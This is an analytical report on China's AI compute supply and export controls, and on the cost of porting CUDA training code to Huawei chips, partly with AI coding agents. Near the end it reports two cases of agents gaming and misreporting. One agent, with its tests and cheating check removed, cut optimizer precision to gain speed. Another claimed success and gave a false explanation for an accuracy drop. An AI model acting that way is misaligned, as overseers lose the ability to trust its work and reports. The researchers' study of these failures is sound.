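For years American law hardly restricted renting computing power. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the government was still trying in August 2026 to work out how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

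The November 19 rule covers any data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips that they know will go to such a data center now needs a license. The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. A company could still rent a small cluster without bringing the data center under the rule, but not one as large as the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. Morrison Foerster notes that data centers count together if their operator has networked them to work as a whole. An operator could stay under the limit by keeping its sites separate, but then a customer could not use them for one large training run.

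Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until about February 17, 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted users from getting around the limits on physical shipments.

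ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1,026,000 H100e of rented computing power, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It listed the clusters abroad that Chinese companies had reportedly built or rented, estimated a size range for each, and multiplied the total to allow for clusters it had missed. The largest unknown is a site in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The four big American cloud providers all declined to tell ChinaTalk what percentage of their computing power serves Chinese firms.

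The delay in communicating with these chips should not prevent Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk suspects it would. The fast exchanges in training take place between chips in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing loses only a fraction of a second on each command. Moving the training data is harder, but the engineers who flew to Malaysia solved that problem by carrying 80 terabytes in their suitcases.

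The rented supply may already be shrinking. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Megaspeed

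Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Megaspeed's ties to China raise doubts about whether it met that condition. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and that journalists who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

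Late that year Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request. It found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a statement on December 23, 2025, it said inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has since called the claims "debunked." It says it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't published a count. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found $787 million of imports after that, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*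 (2026). In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Until somebody publishes an inventory, the 50,000 chips could belong in either column. Nvidia's account can't settle the question, because Nvidia sold the chips and is now investigating a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive. The answer would change the national totals moderately. Epoch estimates that the missing chips, most of them Blackwells, amount to about 111,000 H100e, over a third of all the smuggling it found in public allegations. A Chinese company might be able to train on the chips wherever they are, but the new rule could cut off a tenant in Malaysia and can't affect chips already in China.

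Companies can also rent smuggled chips. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that list Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, as a renter of banned Nvidia servers inside China. The company renting them out is a drone distributor, and its supplier was an arm of an internet liquor business. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### Chips made in China

Each Huawei Ascend that a Chinese lab uses lowers the share of its computing power that could run stolen CUDA kernels unmodified. ChinaTalk counts about 1.25 million Ascends, equal to 701,000 H100e. Chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers add about 203,000 H100e, which brings the domestic total to 904,000, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a similar number of Ascends, 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. It adds that Huawei depended on more than 2.9 million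 processor dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for it in violation of export controls.

Huawei's production is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia would produce. The share rises to only 6 percent at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei.

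Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an accelerator's processor. Chinese factories make little of it, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Half of the Ascend chips Huawei plans for 2026 use slower memory and suit one stage of running trained models.

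The 4 percent figure compares Huawei with everything Nvidia sells worldwide, most of which never reaches a Chinese user. In China, by contrast, Huawei's output for 2026 alone has about twice the computing power of all the Nvidia chips the country bought legally up to 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, measured by theoretical speed and excluding smuggled chips. These comparisons don't measure how well the chips train models.

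### The share that runs CUDA

Published totals for China differ widely, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Legal imports | Smuggled | Chinese-made | Rented abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners, end of 2025 | Yes | No | Huawei only | No | Just over 5% of the world's AI computing power |
| Epoch AI, customs and production data since 2022 | Yes | Where trade records reveal them | Yes | No | About 10% of the world's |
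| ChinaTalk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.8 million H100e (1.8 to 4.8 million), about 14% of the world's |

The three figures are roughly consistent. Smuggled chips are about 3 percent of the world's computing power by Epoch's median estimate, and the smaller Chinese chipmakers add about 1 percent. Adding both to the first figure gives roughly the second. Rented chips add about another 5 percent, which brings the total close to ChinaTalk's.

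Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's central figures put the share at 52 percent. A year of rising Huawei production could explain why Grunewald's estimate is slightly lower.

ChinaTalk's ranges also give a range for Nvidia's share of the total. The outer columns below use the end of each estimate's range that makes that share lowest or highest. All figures except those in the last row are in thousands of H100e.

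| | Lowest Nvidia share | Central | Highest Nvidia share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, bought legally | 373 | 441 | 548 |
| Nvidia, smuggled | 194 | 452 | 1,345 |
| Nvidia, rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 |
| AMD | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Chinese-made | 1,100 | 904 | 560 |
| **Share that runs CUDA** | **51%** | **67%** | **86%** |

The estimates are unlikely to all err in the same direction, so the true share is probably well inside these limits. Using Epoch's higher median for smuggling raises the central figure only to 70 percent. The calculation counts all smuggled and rented chips as Nvidia's. That is nearly right for the smuggled chips, but some rented ones may be AMD's or Google's, which would lower the share a little.

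Without rented chips, the central share falls to 49 percent. Roughly half of the computing power physically in China therefore runs CUDA.

Nvidia's share was probably lower by late 2026. Adding legally bought Nvidia chips, perhaps an eighth of the total, to Grunewald's "almost half" gives about 60 percent, and Huawei's growth lowers the share each year. If Chinese companies had gained only Huawei's expected output and 40,000 H200s in 2026, Nvidia's share would be 52 percent at the end of the year. Losing every rented chip would then cut it to 34 percent. Smuggling continued in 2026, so both figures are too low as forecasts, but the difference between them shows how much Nvidia's share now depends on renting.

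### Why the count misleads

A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, and a national total includes many chips that nobody could connect like this. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 smuggled chips from him at a time. Another described a single order of 2,000, which would be almost enough to train DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them.

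Mixing chip types can waste the faster chips' capacity. In ordinary training, each chip processes its share of the data, then all the chips combine their results before the next step. If a lab joins 1,000 B200s to 1,000 H100s and gives each chip an equal share, the B200s finish early and wait. The cluster then works like 2,000 H100s, even though it counts as 3,500 H100e. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but then they have to retune the code for that mixture.

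Training also uses only a small part of the total. ChinaTalk's companion article, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated the number of chips in use from the models that Chinese companies train and the services they run. It put the dedicated training pool at about 128,000 H100e, under 5 percent of the national total, and noted that training needs the best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. This rough figure is based on DeepSeek's published training hours and guesses about other labs. The article's overall total was also 2.8 million H100e, but the match is weak confirmation because the total depends on an assumption that 20 percent of all Chinese chips are busy at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would have doubled it.

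H100e also hides differences between generations. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models because its memory is faster. For stolen code, the chips' generation can matter more than their H100e total. Epoch's figures for 2025 imply that smugglers brought about 130,000 Blackwells into China that year. A kernel that uses Blackwell-specific instructions would run on those and on rented Blackwells, but not on any chip that China has bought legally.

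National totals are also a poor guide to what any one lab has. ByteDance may have a huge cluster in Johor while a university group has only a few hundred A800s. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses Ascend chips and has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch. A team that worked only there could not run stolen CUDA kernels, however many Nvidia chips other Chinese companies had. An American lab that wants to know who could use its code therefore has to estimate the Nvidia holdings of the most likely thieves and their customers one by one.

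Renting chips is also risky for somebody with stolen code. The provider controls the building and the network, can keep records of who used which machines, and may have to hand them to American investigators. Buyers of licensed H200s must already screen their remote users, and exporters have to give BIS a list of users with ties to China and several other countries. Still, providers rarely have a reason to read a customer's programs, and a customer with a whole cluster to itself can keep its files encrypted until it needs them. The greater danger is losing the chips partway through a training run, which could now happen to any Chinese company whose provider has no license by February.

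## What moving training code off Nvidia has cost Chinese labs

About half of the computing power physically in China can't run CUDA, so a lab that wants to use it has to port its training code. Porting takes engineers weeks or months, once for each codebase. The chips then usually deliver a smaller share of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's would, and this loss recurs in every training run.

Suppose a model takes 90 days to train on Nvidia chips. On Ascends with the same total theoretical speed, but with code that is 73 percent as efficient, it takes 123 days. If porting takes another 90 days, the first model is ready after 213 days, but the next one takes only 123. Lost speed therefore matters more than porting time to anyone who plans to train several models.

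### What the estimates measure

The best-known figures from practitioners measure different costs:

| Figure | Who gave it | Cost it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About three months of disruption | An executive at a large Chinese technology company, 2025 | Porting |
| Three extra months per model | iFlytek's chairman, 2025 | Mostly lost speed |
| At least 50% more time and expense | A researcher, 2026 | Both together |
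| About one month, or more than six | Industry estimates, 2026 | Porting |

The executive's figure was a forecast, since the biggest companies were only starting to test alternatives when the Financial Times published *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia* in May 2025. The article also reports that moving training code from CUDA to CANN often takes significant help from Huawei's engineers.

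iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that American rules have kept from buying advanced chips since 2019, also gave a figure of three months. But its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, blamed the need for more computing resources than Nvidia chips would require, according to Jiang, in *iFlytek says using local chips in AI models extends development time*. The company would pay that cost again for each model. Liu also said that the Ascend 910B's training efficiency had risen from 25 percent of the Nvidia A800's at the end of 2024 to 73 percent. At the first figure iFlytek needed four Ascends to do the work of one A800, and at the second about 1.4.

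The 2026 figures come from an August report in the South China Morning Post. ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) attributes the 50 percent figure to one researcher. Lost speed alone could explain that figure, since chips two-thirds as efficient take 50 percent longer to finish the same run.

Comparing one month with six understates the difference in work because it ignores team size. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips*, another summary of the report, gives about one extra month for open models such as DeepSeek's and more than six months of work by a large team for Moonshot's Kimi K3. ChinaTechNews.com gives "a few developers and several additional weeks" for the open models and roughly ten engineers for over half a year for Kimi K3. That is perhaps three or four engineer-months against more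 than 60.

Both summaries attribute the gap mainly to access to code. Engineers can modify DeepSeek's public code and reuse other people's ports of it. With a closed model, they don't have the source code and have to rebuild parts of the training process. Moonshot has its own source code, so the six-month figure seems to describe an outsider's task better than Moonshot's. It doesn't show that K3 is six times as hard to port as a DeepSeek model.

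### CANN since 2024

Estimates also go out of date because Huawei keeps improving CANN. *Closed in Code*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter citing the Chinese outlet Leiphone, reports that CANN's coverage of the operations AI developers use rose from under 30 percent in early 2024 to 80–90 percent by mid-2026. One team told Leiphone that migrations that once took months now took a week.

Until August 2025, Huawei distributed important parts of CANN, such as its compilers and libraries, without their source code. It then announced that it was opening the code, which Tom's Hardware expected to speed up bug fixes (*Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*). On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published Ascend support for its own libraries, according to Shan and Patel's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). The libraries include DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for communication between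 experts and FlashMLA for attention. Any lab with Ascend chips can now download some of the kernels and communication code it would otherwise have to write.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, a field study from July 2026, reports that the version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend chips only partly matches the CUDA version, with gaps that vary from release to release. vLLM is a popular program for running finished models. Shan and Patel are more positive about Huawei's software ecosystem, which they call "already mature."

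The percentage of supported operations is a poor measure of speed, because an operation can give the right answer while leaving most of the chip idle. China AI Dispatch repeats a claim that one team reached 65 percent model FLOPs utilization (MFU) on Huawei's Ascend chips. That is almost double the best result with a published method, and the claim doesn't include details of the model or the number of chips, so it is best left out of estimates.

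### DeepSeek's failure and its return

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and given up. Chinese authorities had reportedly persuaded the company to switch. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek's engineers ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in CANN. They went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for running models.

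DeepSeek has not confirmed this. If it's true, the causes matter for anyone trying to port stolen code. Better software could fix the limitations in CANN but could only partly make up for slow connections. Tom's Hardware also suggests that DeepSeek may have started working with CANN only that spring. If so, the port may have failed because a few months were too short, rather than because it was impossible. A month later, DeepSeek was still using Huawei chips to train some smaller models, according to a report by The Information cited in the Taipei Times (2025).

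DeepSeek then spent several months working with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer to rewrite parts of the code for V4, its next large model, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). When the preview came out in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. DeepSeek said in its technical report that it had verified its method of spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend hardware, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). In these statements, neither company specified how much of the training was done on Ascend chips.

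It is unclear which stage of V4's training ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is the most demanding stage. Much of post-training consists of generating answers, which is closer to everyday use. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) examined a leaked investor call in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculated that this many could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, but found no proof that Ascends pre-trained V4.

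A clearer test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Ascend 950s as the main hardware for training V5 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Eastmoney, citing several people in the industry, reports that the plan covers pre-training (2026, *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练*).

### Pre-training on Chinese chips

*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June 2026 that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. The strongest counterexample is LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens using "AI ASIC superpods," or groups of tightly connected AI accelerators, and says it never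 had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

The card doesn't name the chip or give an MFU. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* gives the usual figure of more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, which Cunningham attributes to Meituan. But XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* traces the number to Chinese media and says Meituan's official material gives no total.

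Cunningham tries to identify the chip from its memory, which Meituan says is smaller than the H800's 80 gigabytes. That seems to point to the Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, rather than the newer 910C, which has 128. But engineers who trained on the 910C count 64 gigabytes per processor, apparently because each chip contains two processors. If Meituan counted the same way, its accelerators could be 910C processors, and 50,000 of them might be 25,000 chips.

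LongCat also doesn't show how much speed Meituan lost. Cunningham estimates that pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations, using the usual six operations per active parameter per token. He then assumes an MFU of 30 percent, which Huawei reported for its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends, and allows for time lost to failures. This gives 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. That is loosely consistent with the "millions of accelerator-days" on Meituan's card, but the 30 percent MFU is an assumption.

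Meituan's engineers designed LongCat and its cluster around the chips, so it is also not a simple port. To cope with the chips' small memory, they split the work in six ways instead of the usual five, according to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips*. They also say the cluster's layout raised pre-training speed by about 30 percent. China Telecom did something similar with Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Its engineers and Huawei's adjusted the model to suit the chip's weaker vector units, which handle operations other than matrix multiplication, and tuned the training system. Speed rose by 15 to 30 percent, according to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

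These runs show that Chinese labs can complete pre-training without Nvidia, but not how common this is. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 3,876 popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It found signs of Nvidia hardware in 1,581 of them and no sign of any training chip in more than 40 percent. Zhipu was the only prominent lab whose documents recorded training on Ascends. The search treated a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, so it may have counted some models whose documentation only explains how to run them on Nvidia chips.

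Chinese labs also have a reason to say little about their work with Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 the US government warned that using the chips anywhere in the world could lead to criminal penalties, and companies testing them kept quiet about it, according to the Financial Times. Labs are also more likely to publicize a successful training run than a failed one, so the known cases probably make porting code look easier than it is.

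Labs with access to Nvidia chips still seem to prefer them. An analyst at the research firm Omdia says in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (November 2026) that Chinese companies still train on cutting-edge Nvidia hardware.

### The best measurement: post-training V4 Pro

The most detailed account of lost speed comes from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which post-trained DeepSeek's V4 Pro on Ascend 910Cs. The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, while methods that need less compute update only a small part. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* puts the cluster at 1,000 chips or more. Press reports gave a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 34.9 percent, but the team's paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), gives 34.22 percent.

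The team started from a public recipe for training V4 on Ascends, which worked but reached an MFU of only 11.67 percent. They then measured where the time went and made three kinds of changes:

1. **Dividing the model differently.** Communication took 52 percent of the chips' active time. Because each processor had only 64 gigabytes of memory, the simplest way to fit the model was to split many matrices four ways, which required constant exchanges. The engineers split the attention layers only two ways and left each expert whole.
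2. **Moving data off the chips.** Training stores several extra numbers for each parameter to guide the next adjustment. The team kept these in the memory of the ordinary processors and fetched each batch while the chips were updating the previous one. This freed memory for the model's calculations.
3. **Rewriting kernels.** One training step launched 206,503 separate kernels, most of which finished within 20 microseconds. Engineers merged many of them so that the data could stay in fast memory. They also worked on the sparse-attention kernel used in adjusting the weights, which took 17 percent of computing time although its arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that. An AI agent did some of this tuning.

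Together these changes made training 2.93 times as fast. The first also shows how a technique can lose its value on another chip. The team rejected a version of DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for hiding communication on its H800s, because it would have needed too much memory and the Ascend system's fast links had already cut the exchanges between experts to 14.5 percent of communication time. The team took the idea of using different splits for attention and experts from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public training framework, and it worked well.

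Training on Nvidia chips also leaves capacity unused, so an MFU of 34 percent doesn't mean that the team lost 66 percent of its speed by leaving Nvidia. Zhao and colleagues reported an MFU of 39 to 44 percent for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, depending on how one counts the arithmetic in attention. Compared with that, the public recipe was 27 to 30 percent as efficient as training on Nvidia, and the tuned code was 78 to 88 percent as efficient. The comparison is rough, because V3 and V4 are different models and V3's figure comes from pre-training. Still, the improvement is close to iFlytek's rise from 25 to 73 percent on another chip.

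### From these labs to a thief

DeepSeek, iFlytek and China Telecom were working with their own models, and could ask the people who had written the code why a kernel used a certain block size or what a strange setting was for. A thief couldn't ask them, and might also hesitate to show stolen code to Huawei's engineers, because each extra person makes discovery more likely. A state-backed group would worry less about this.

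The Shenzhen team is the closest match to a thief because it had not created V4. DoNews' *华为昇腾910C芯片成功完成1.6万亿DeepSeek全参数后训练* reports that Shenzhen's government announced the result in early June, about six weeks after V4's preview came out. That roughly supports the estimate of one month for open models. But the team had help from Huawei and began with a recipe that already ran on Ascends. A thief with an American lab's code would have no such recipe, and the lab's model might be designed for larger memories and faster links than an Ascend cluster has.

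Stealing a closed model's training code might still make the model easier to port. The six-month estimate for K3 is for engineers who have to rebuild parts of the training process, which a thief could instead read in the code. Porting would probably take more than one month, because nobody would have published a port, but it could take less than six.

A thief with a working Ascend codebase could also avoid most of the porting work. A company like Meituan, which can already train very large models on domestic chips, could put the portable parts of stolen code into its own framework and ignore the rest. The porting estimates all concern moving a whole training operation, so they are a poor guide to how much work such a company would need to do to use stolen code.

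### A range for time and speed

A reasonable estimate for porting a large training codebase to Ascend chips in late 2026 is one to six months. Finishing in about a month requires engineers who know the chips and public code that others have already ported. A small team that lacks important source code or expert help could need about six months, and DeepSeek's experience with R2 suggests that some attempts take longer or fail.

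After tuning, the lab probably loses 10 to 50 percent of the speed it would get from Nvidia chips with the same theoretical speed, and the best guess is about a quarter. The Shenzhen results imply a loss of 12 to 22 percent, Huawei's 30 percent MFU for Pangu Ultra implies 23 to 31 percent, and iFlytek's figure is 27 percent. The high end comes from Cunningham's model, in which an Nvidia GB300 has about five times the theoretical speed of an Ascend 950DT but trains eight to ten times as fast. The range excludes the fivefold gap in theoretical speed, which a lab would face even with perfect software.

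| Period | Time to port | Efficiency compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Months | About 25% at iFlytek by the end of the year |
| 2025 | About three months, with at least one reported failure | About 73% at iFlytek |
| 2026 | About one month for open models, over six for closed ones | 27–30% before tuning and 78–88% after, in Shenzhen |

The speed lost by moving off Nvidia thus fell sharply between 2024 and 2025 and more slowly afterward. The trend in porting time is less certain because the estimates come from different people and cover different jobs. Porting time has clearly fallen for open models, but there are no comparable estimates for closed models before 2026.

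The Shenzhen team's untuned code was barely more efficient, relative to Nvidia, than iFlytek's had been at the end of 2024. Because CANN has improved, a new model is much more likely to run on Ascends at the first attempt, but it may still be less than a third as efficient as it would be on Nvidia chips. Most of the remaining work is finding the slow parts of the code and rewriting them.

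## How far AI tools cut the cost of moving code

AI coding agents can now do much of the work of finding and rewriting slow code. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs the compiler and tests, and tries again when something fails. In 2026, agents wrote complete training frameworks for small models in days, and single kernels for a few dollars each. They did best when they could compare their work with code that already ran on the target chip, but stolen CUDA code doesn't give a thief working code for Huawei's Ascend chips.

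### Building a framework from an empty repository

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeTrain*, had an agent write training frameworks from nothing, each for one model on one kind of chip. General frameworks such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM support many models and chips, and the code that makes this possible slows down every one of them. A framework for a single model can leave that code out. The agent works in three stages:

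1. **Recording a reference.** It runs a trusted framework on the chosen model and saves what that framework computes, including the gradients (the numbers that tell training how to adjust each weight). It also writes the tests that its own framework will have to pass.
2. **Matching the reference exactly.** It writes the new framework until every saved number agrees to the last bit. A single wrong bit counts as a failure and points to the faulty operation. One framework that passed this stage on eight GPUs ran at about 80 percent of Megatron-LM's speed.
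3. **Overtaking the reference.** It may now merge operations and change their order, as long as the model still trains equally well. The system keeps the changes that pass its tests and undoes the rest.

The agent can't edit the tests once it starts writing, and a second agent checks for cheating. When the researchers removed these controls, an agent sped up a 16-billion-parameter model by storing the optimizer's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which might have made the model worse.

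With the controls in place, every framework beat its reference:

| Model | Chips | Reference | Reference MFU | New MFU | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2 H100 | Megatron-LM | 42.4% | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM4 0.5B | 2 H100 | Megatron-LM | 43.9% | 46.1% | 4.9% |
| MiniCPM5 1B | 2 H100 | Megatron-LM | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| MiniCPM5 16B (mixture of experts) | 8 H100 | Megatron-LM | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% |
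| MiniCPM4 8B | 8 H100 | Megatron-LM | 48.7% | 51.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniCPM5 1B | 2 Ascend 910 | MindSpeed | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| MiniCPM5 130M | 2 Ascend 910 | PyTorch | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% |

The two largest gains came where the reference was slowest, so the 33 percent gain for the smallest model reflects the slowness of plain PyTorch on an Ascend more than the agent's ability. The agents were quick, and in a separate run on 16 H100s, the MiniCPM4 0.5B framework overtook Megatron-LM after about ten hours and reached its final speed two to three days later.

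The agent also wrote its own kernels in that run. Its kernel for the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients, reached 45.7 percent of the H100's theoretical speed, compared with 43.4 percent for FlashAttention-3, but its forward kernel was slightly slower than FlashAttention-3's. Adding the new kernels raised the framework's MFU from 41.7 to 44.1 percent. He and colleagues report kernel results like these only for the H100.

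To check that the faster code trained equally good models, the team ran three of the frameworks for much longer. On 32 Ascend chips, the MiniCPM5 1B framework trained for 48,000 steps and ended with almost the same loss as MindSpeed, 1.3227 against 1.3226. Its model averaged 38.2 on eight benchmarks, against 38.9 for MindSpeed's. The gaps were wider on some individual benchmarks. The new framework's model scored 22.0 against 26.7 on a reasoning benchmark and 54.6 against 58.9 on a math benchmark, though it did better on four others. These differences could be chance, but a lab would want several runs before trusting new code with an expensive model.

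The main limit is scale. The largest model had 16 billion parameters, a hundredth the size of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and the longer tests used at most 32 chips. A large lab's framework also has to keep thousands of chips working when some fail. The team says nobody has yet demonstrated the method on larger models or tested whether such a framework is easy to maintain over the years.

### When the working code is on the wrong chip

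ForgeTrain's Ascend results are limited evidence about lock-in because engineers had already moved both references to Ascend before the agent started. For the 1B model, the reference was MindSpeed, Huawei's library for training large models on Ascends, which the team ran on top of Megatron's core code. For the 130M model, it was PyTorch running on Ascend. The agent built a better Ascend framework by first imitating an existing one, not by converting CUDA code.

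A thief moving stolen code to a different kind of chip couldn't rely on the exact-matching stage, because chips round numbers differently and correct programs for two kinds of chip will disagree in the last few bits. The thief could compare results within a tolerance instead, but could then mistake small errors for rounding differences. It would be easier to match a public Ascend framework exactly and then add the stolen techniques during the third stage.

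*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) tested moving existing code more directly, by having an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 move ten research projects from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPUs. Eight kept their original result on a TPU. Half the projects cost less than $10 in AI usage and took under two hours of the agent's time, but a person had to step in 2.4 times per project on average. Only one project passed the first check on the agent's first modified attempt.

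Of 70 attempts to run the code, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. Half of those 26 were inefficiencies, such as compiling the same program repeatedly, and a few changed the calculation.

The clearest example came when Sun and colleagues moved one project from a single TPU to four. Training code often clips gradients, which means it shrinks any update above a set size. The original code did this once for each batch of 32 examples. On four TPUs, each chip clipped the gradient for its own eight examples before the chips averaged their results. Accuracy fell from 86.53 to 84.89 percent, which erased the advantage of the method the project was meant to demonstrate. The agent reported success, and when asked about the gap, it attributed it to the TPU's number format. That couldn't be the cause, because a single TPU reached 86.54 percent with the same format.

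This test used small models, mostly on one chip. Code for a large cluster has many more steps in which chips combine their results, and a mistake in any of them could slightly damage a model without stopping the run. The researchers caught the mistake in this test because they had results from the original code on a GPU. A thief would need access to Nvidia chips to make the same comparison, though a few rented ones would be enough for small tests.

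### Writing kernels for unfamiliar chips

Kernels are the part of a codebase most closely tied to the chip. Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *KernelGenBench*, asked agents to write the same 110 PyTorch operators for six hardware platforms: Nvidia, the Chinese chipmakers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two that the researchers could not name for commercial reasons. The agents wrote in Triton, a Python-like language that each platform's compiler translates into instructions for its own chips. They had 30 minutes per operator. The table gives the percentage of operators that passed every test for six of the 15 combinations of agent and model:

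| Agent and model | Nvidia | Moore Threads | Hygon | Iluvatar CoreX | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 92 | 93 | 88 | 83 | 89 | 96 |
| AKO4all, Opus 4.6 | 91 | 88 | 88 | 80 | 84 | 86 |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.0 | 72 | 65 | 65 | 37 | 65 | 59 |
| AutoKernel, GLM-5.0 | 87 | 56 | 64 | 25 | 53 | 59 |
| AutoKernel, MiniMax M-2.5 | 66 | 71 | 66 | 50 | 61 | 71 |
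| Opus 4.6, one attempt without feedback | 39 | 44 | 37 | 38 | 46 | 38 |

AutoKernel, an agent built for writing kernels, scored 87 percent on Nvidia but 25 percent on Iluvatar CoreX using the model GLM-5.0. Claude Code, a general coding agent, used the stronger Opus 4.6 and scored only nine points lower on Iluvatar than on Nvidia, and slightly higher on two other platforms. Such a large drop is therefore not typical of the best agents. The platforms also caused some of the failures. Iluvatar's compiler sometimes hung or crashed, and at least 10 of the 110 operators ran into features it didn't support.

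Correct kernels can still be slow. On five of the platforms, Claude Code's successful kernels ran at 80 to 89 percent of the speed of the existing PyTorch operators, but on Platform A they ran at 18 percent. AKO4all, which keeps improving a kernel after it works, matched or beat PyTorch's speed on every platform except Platform A, where it reached 30 percent.

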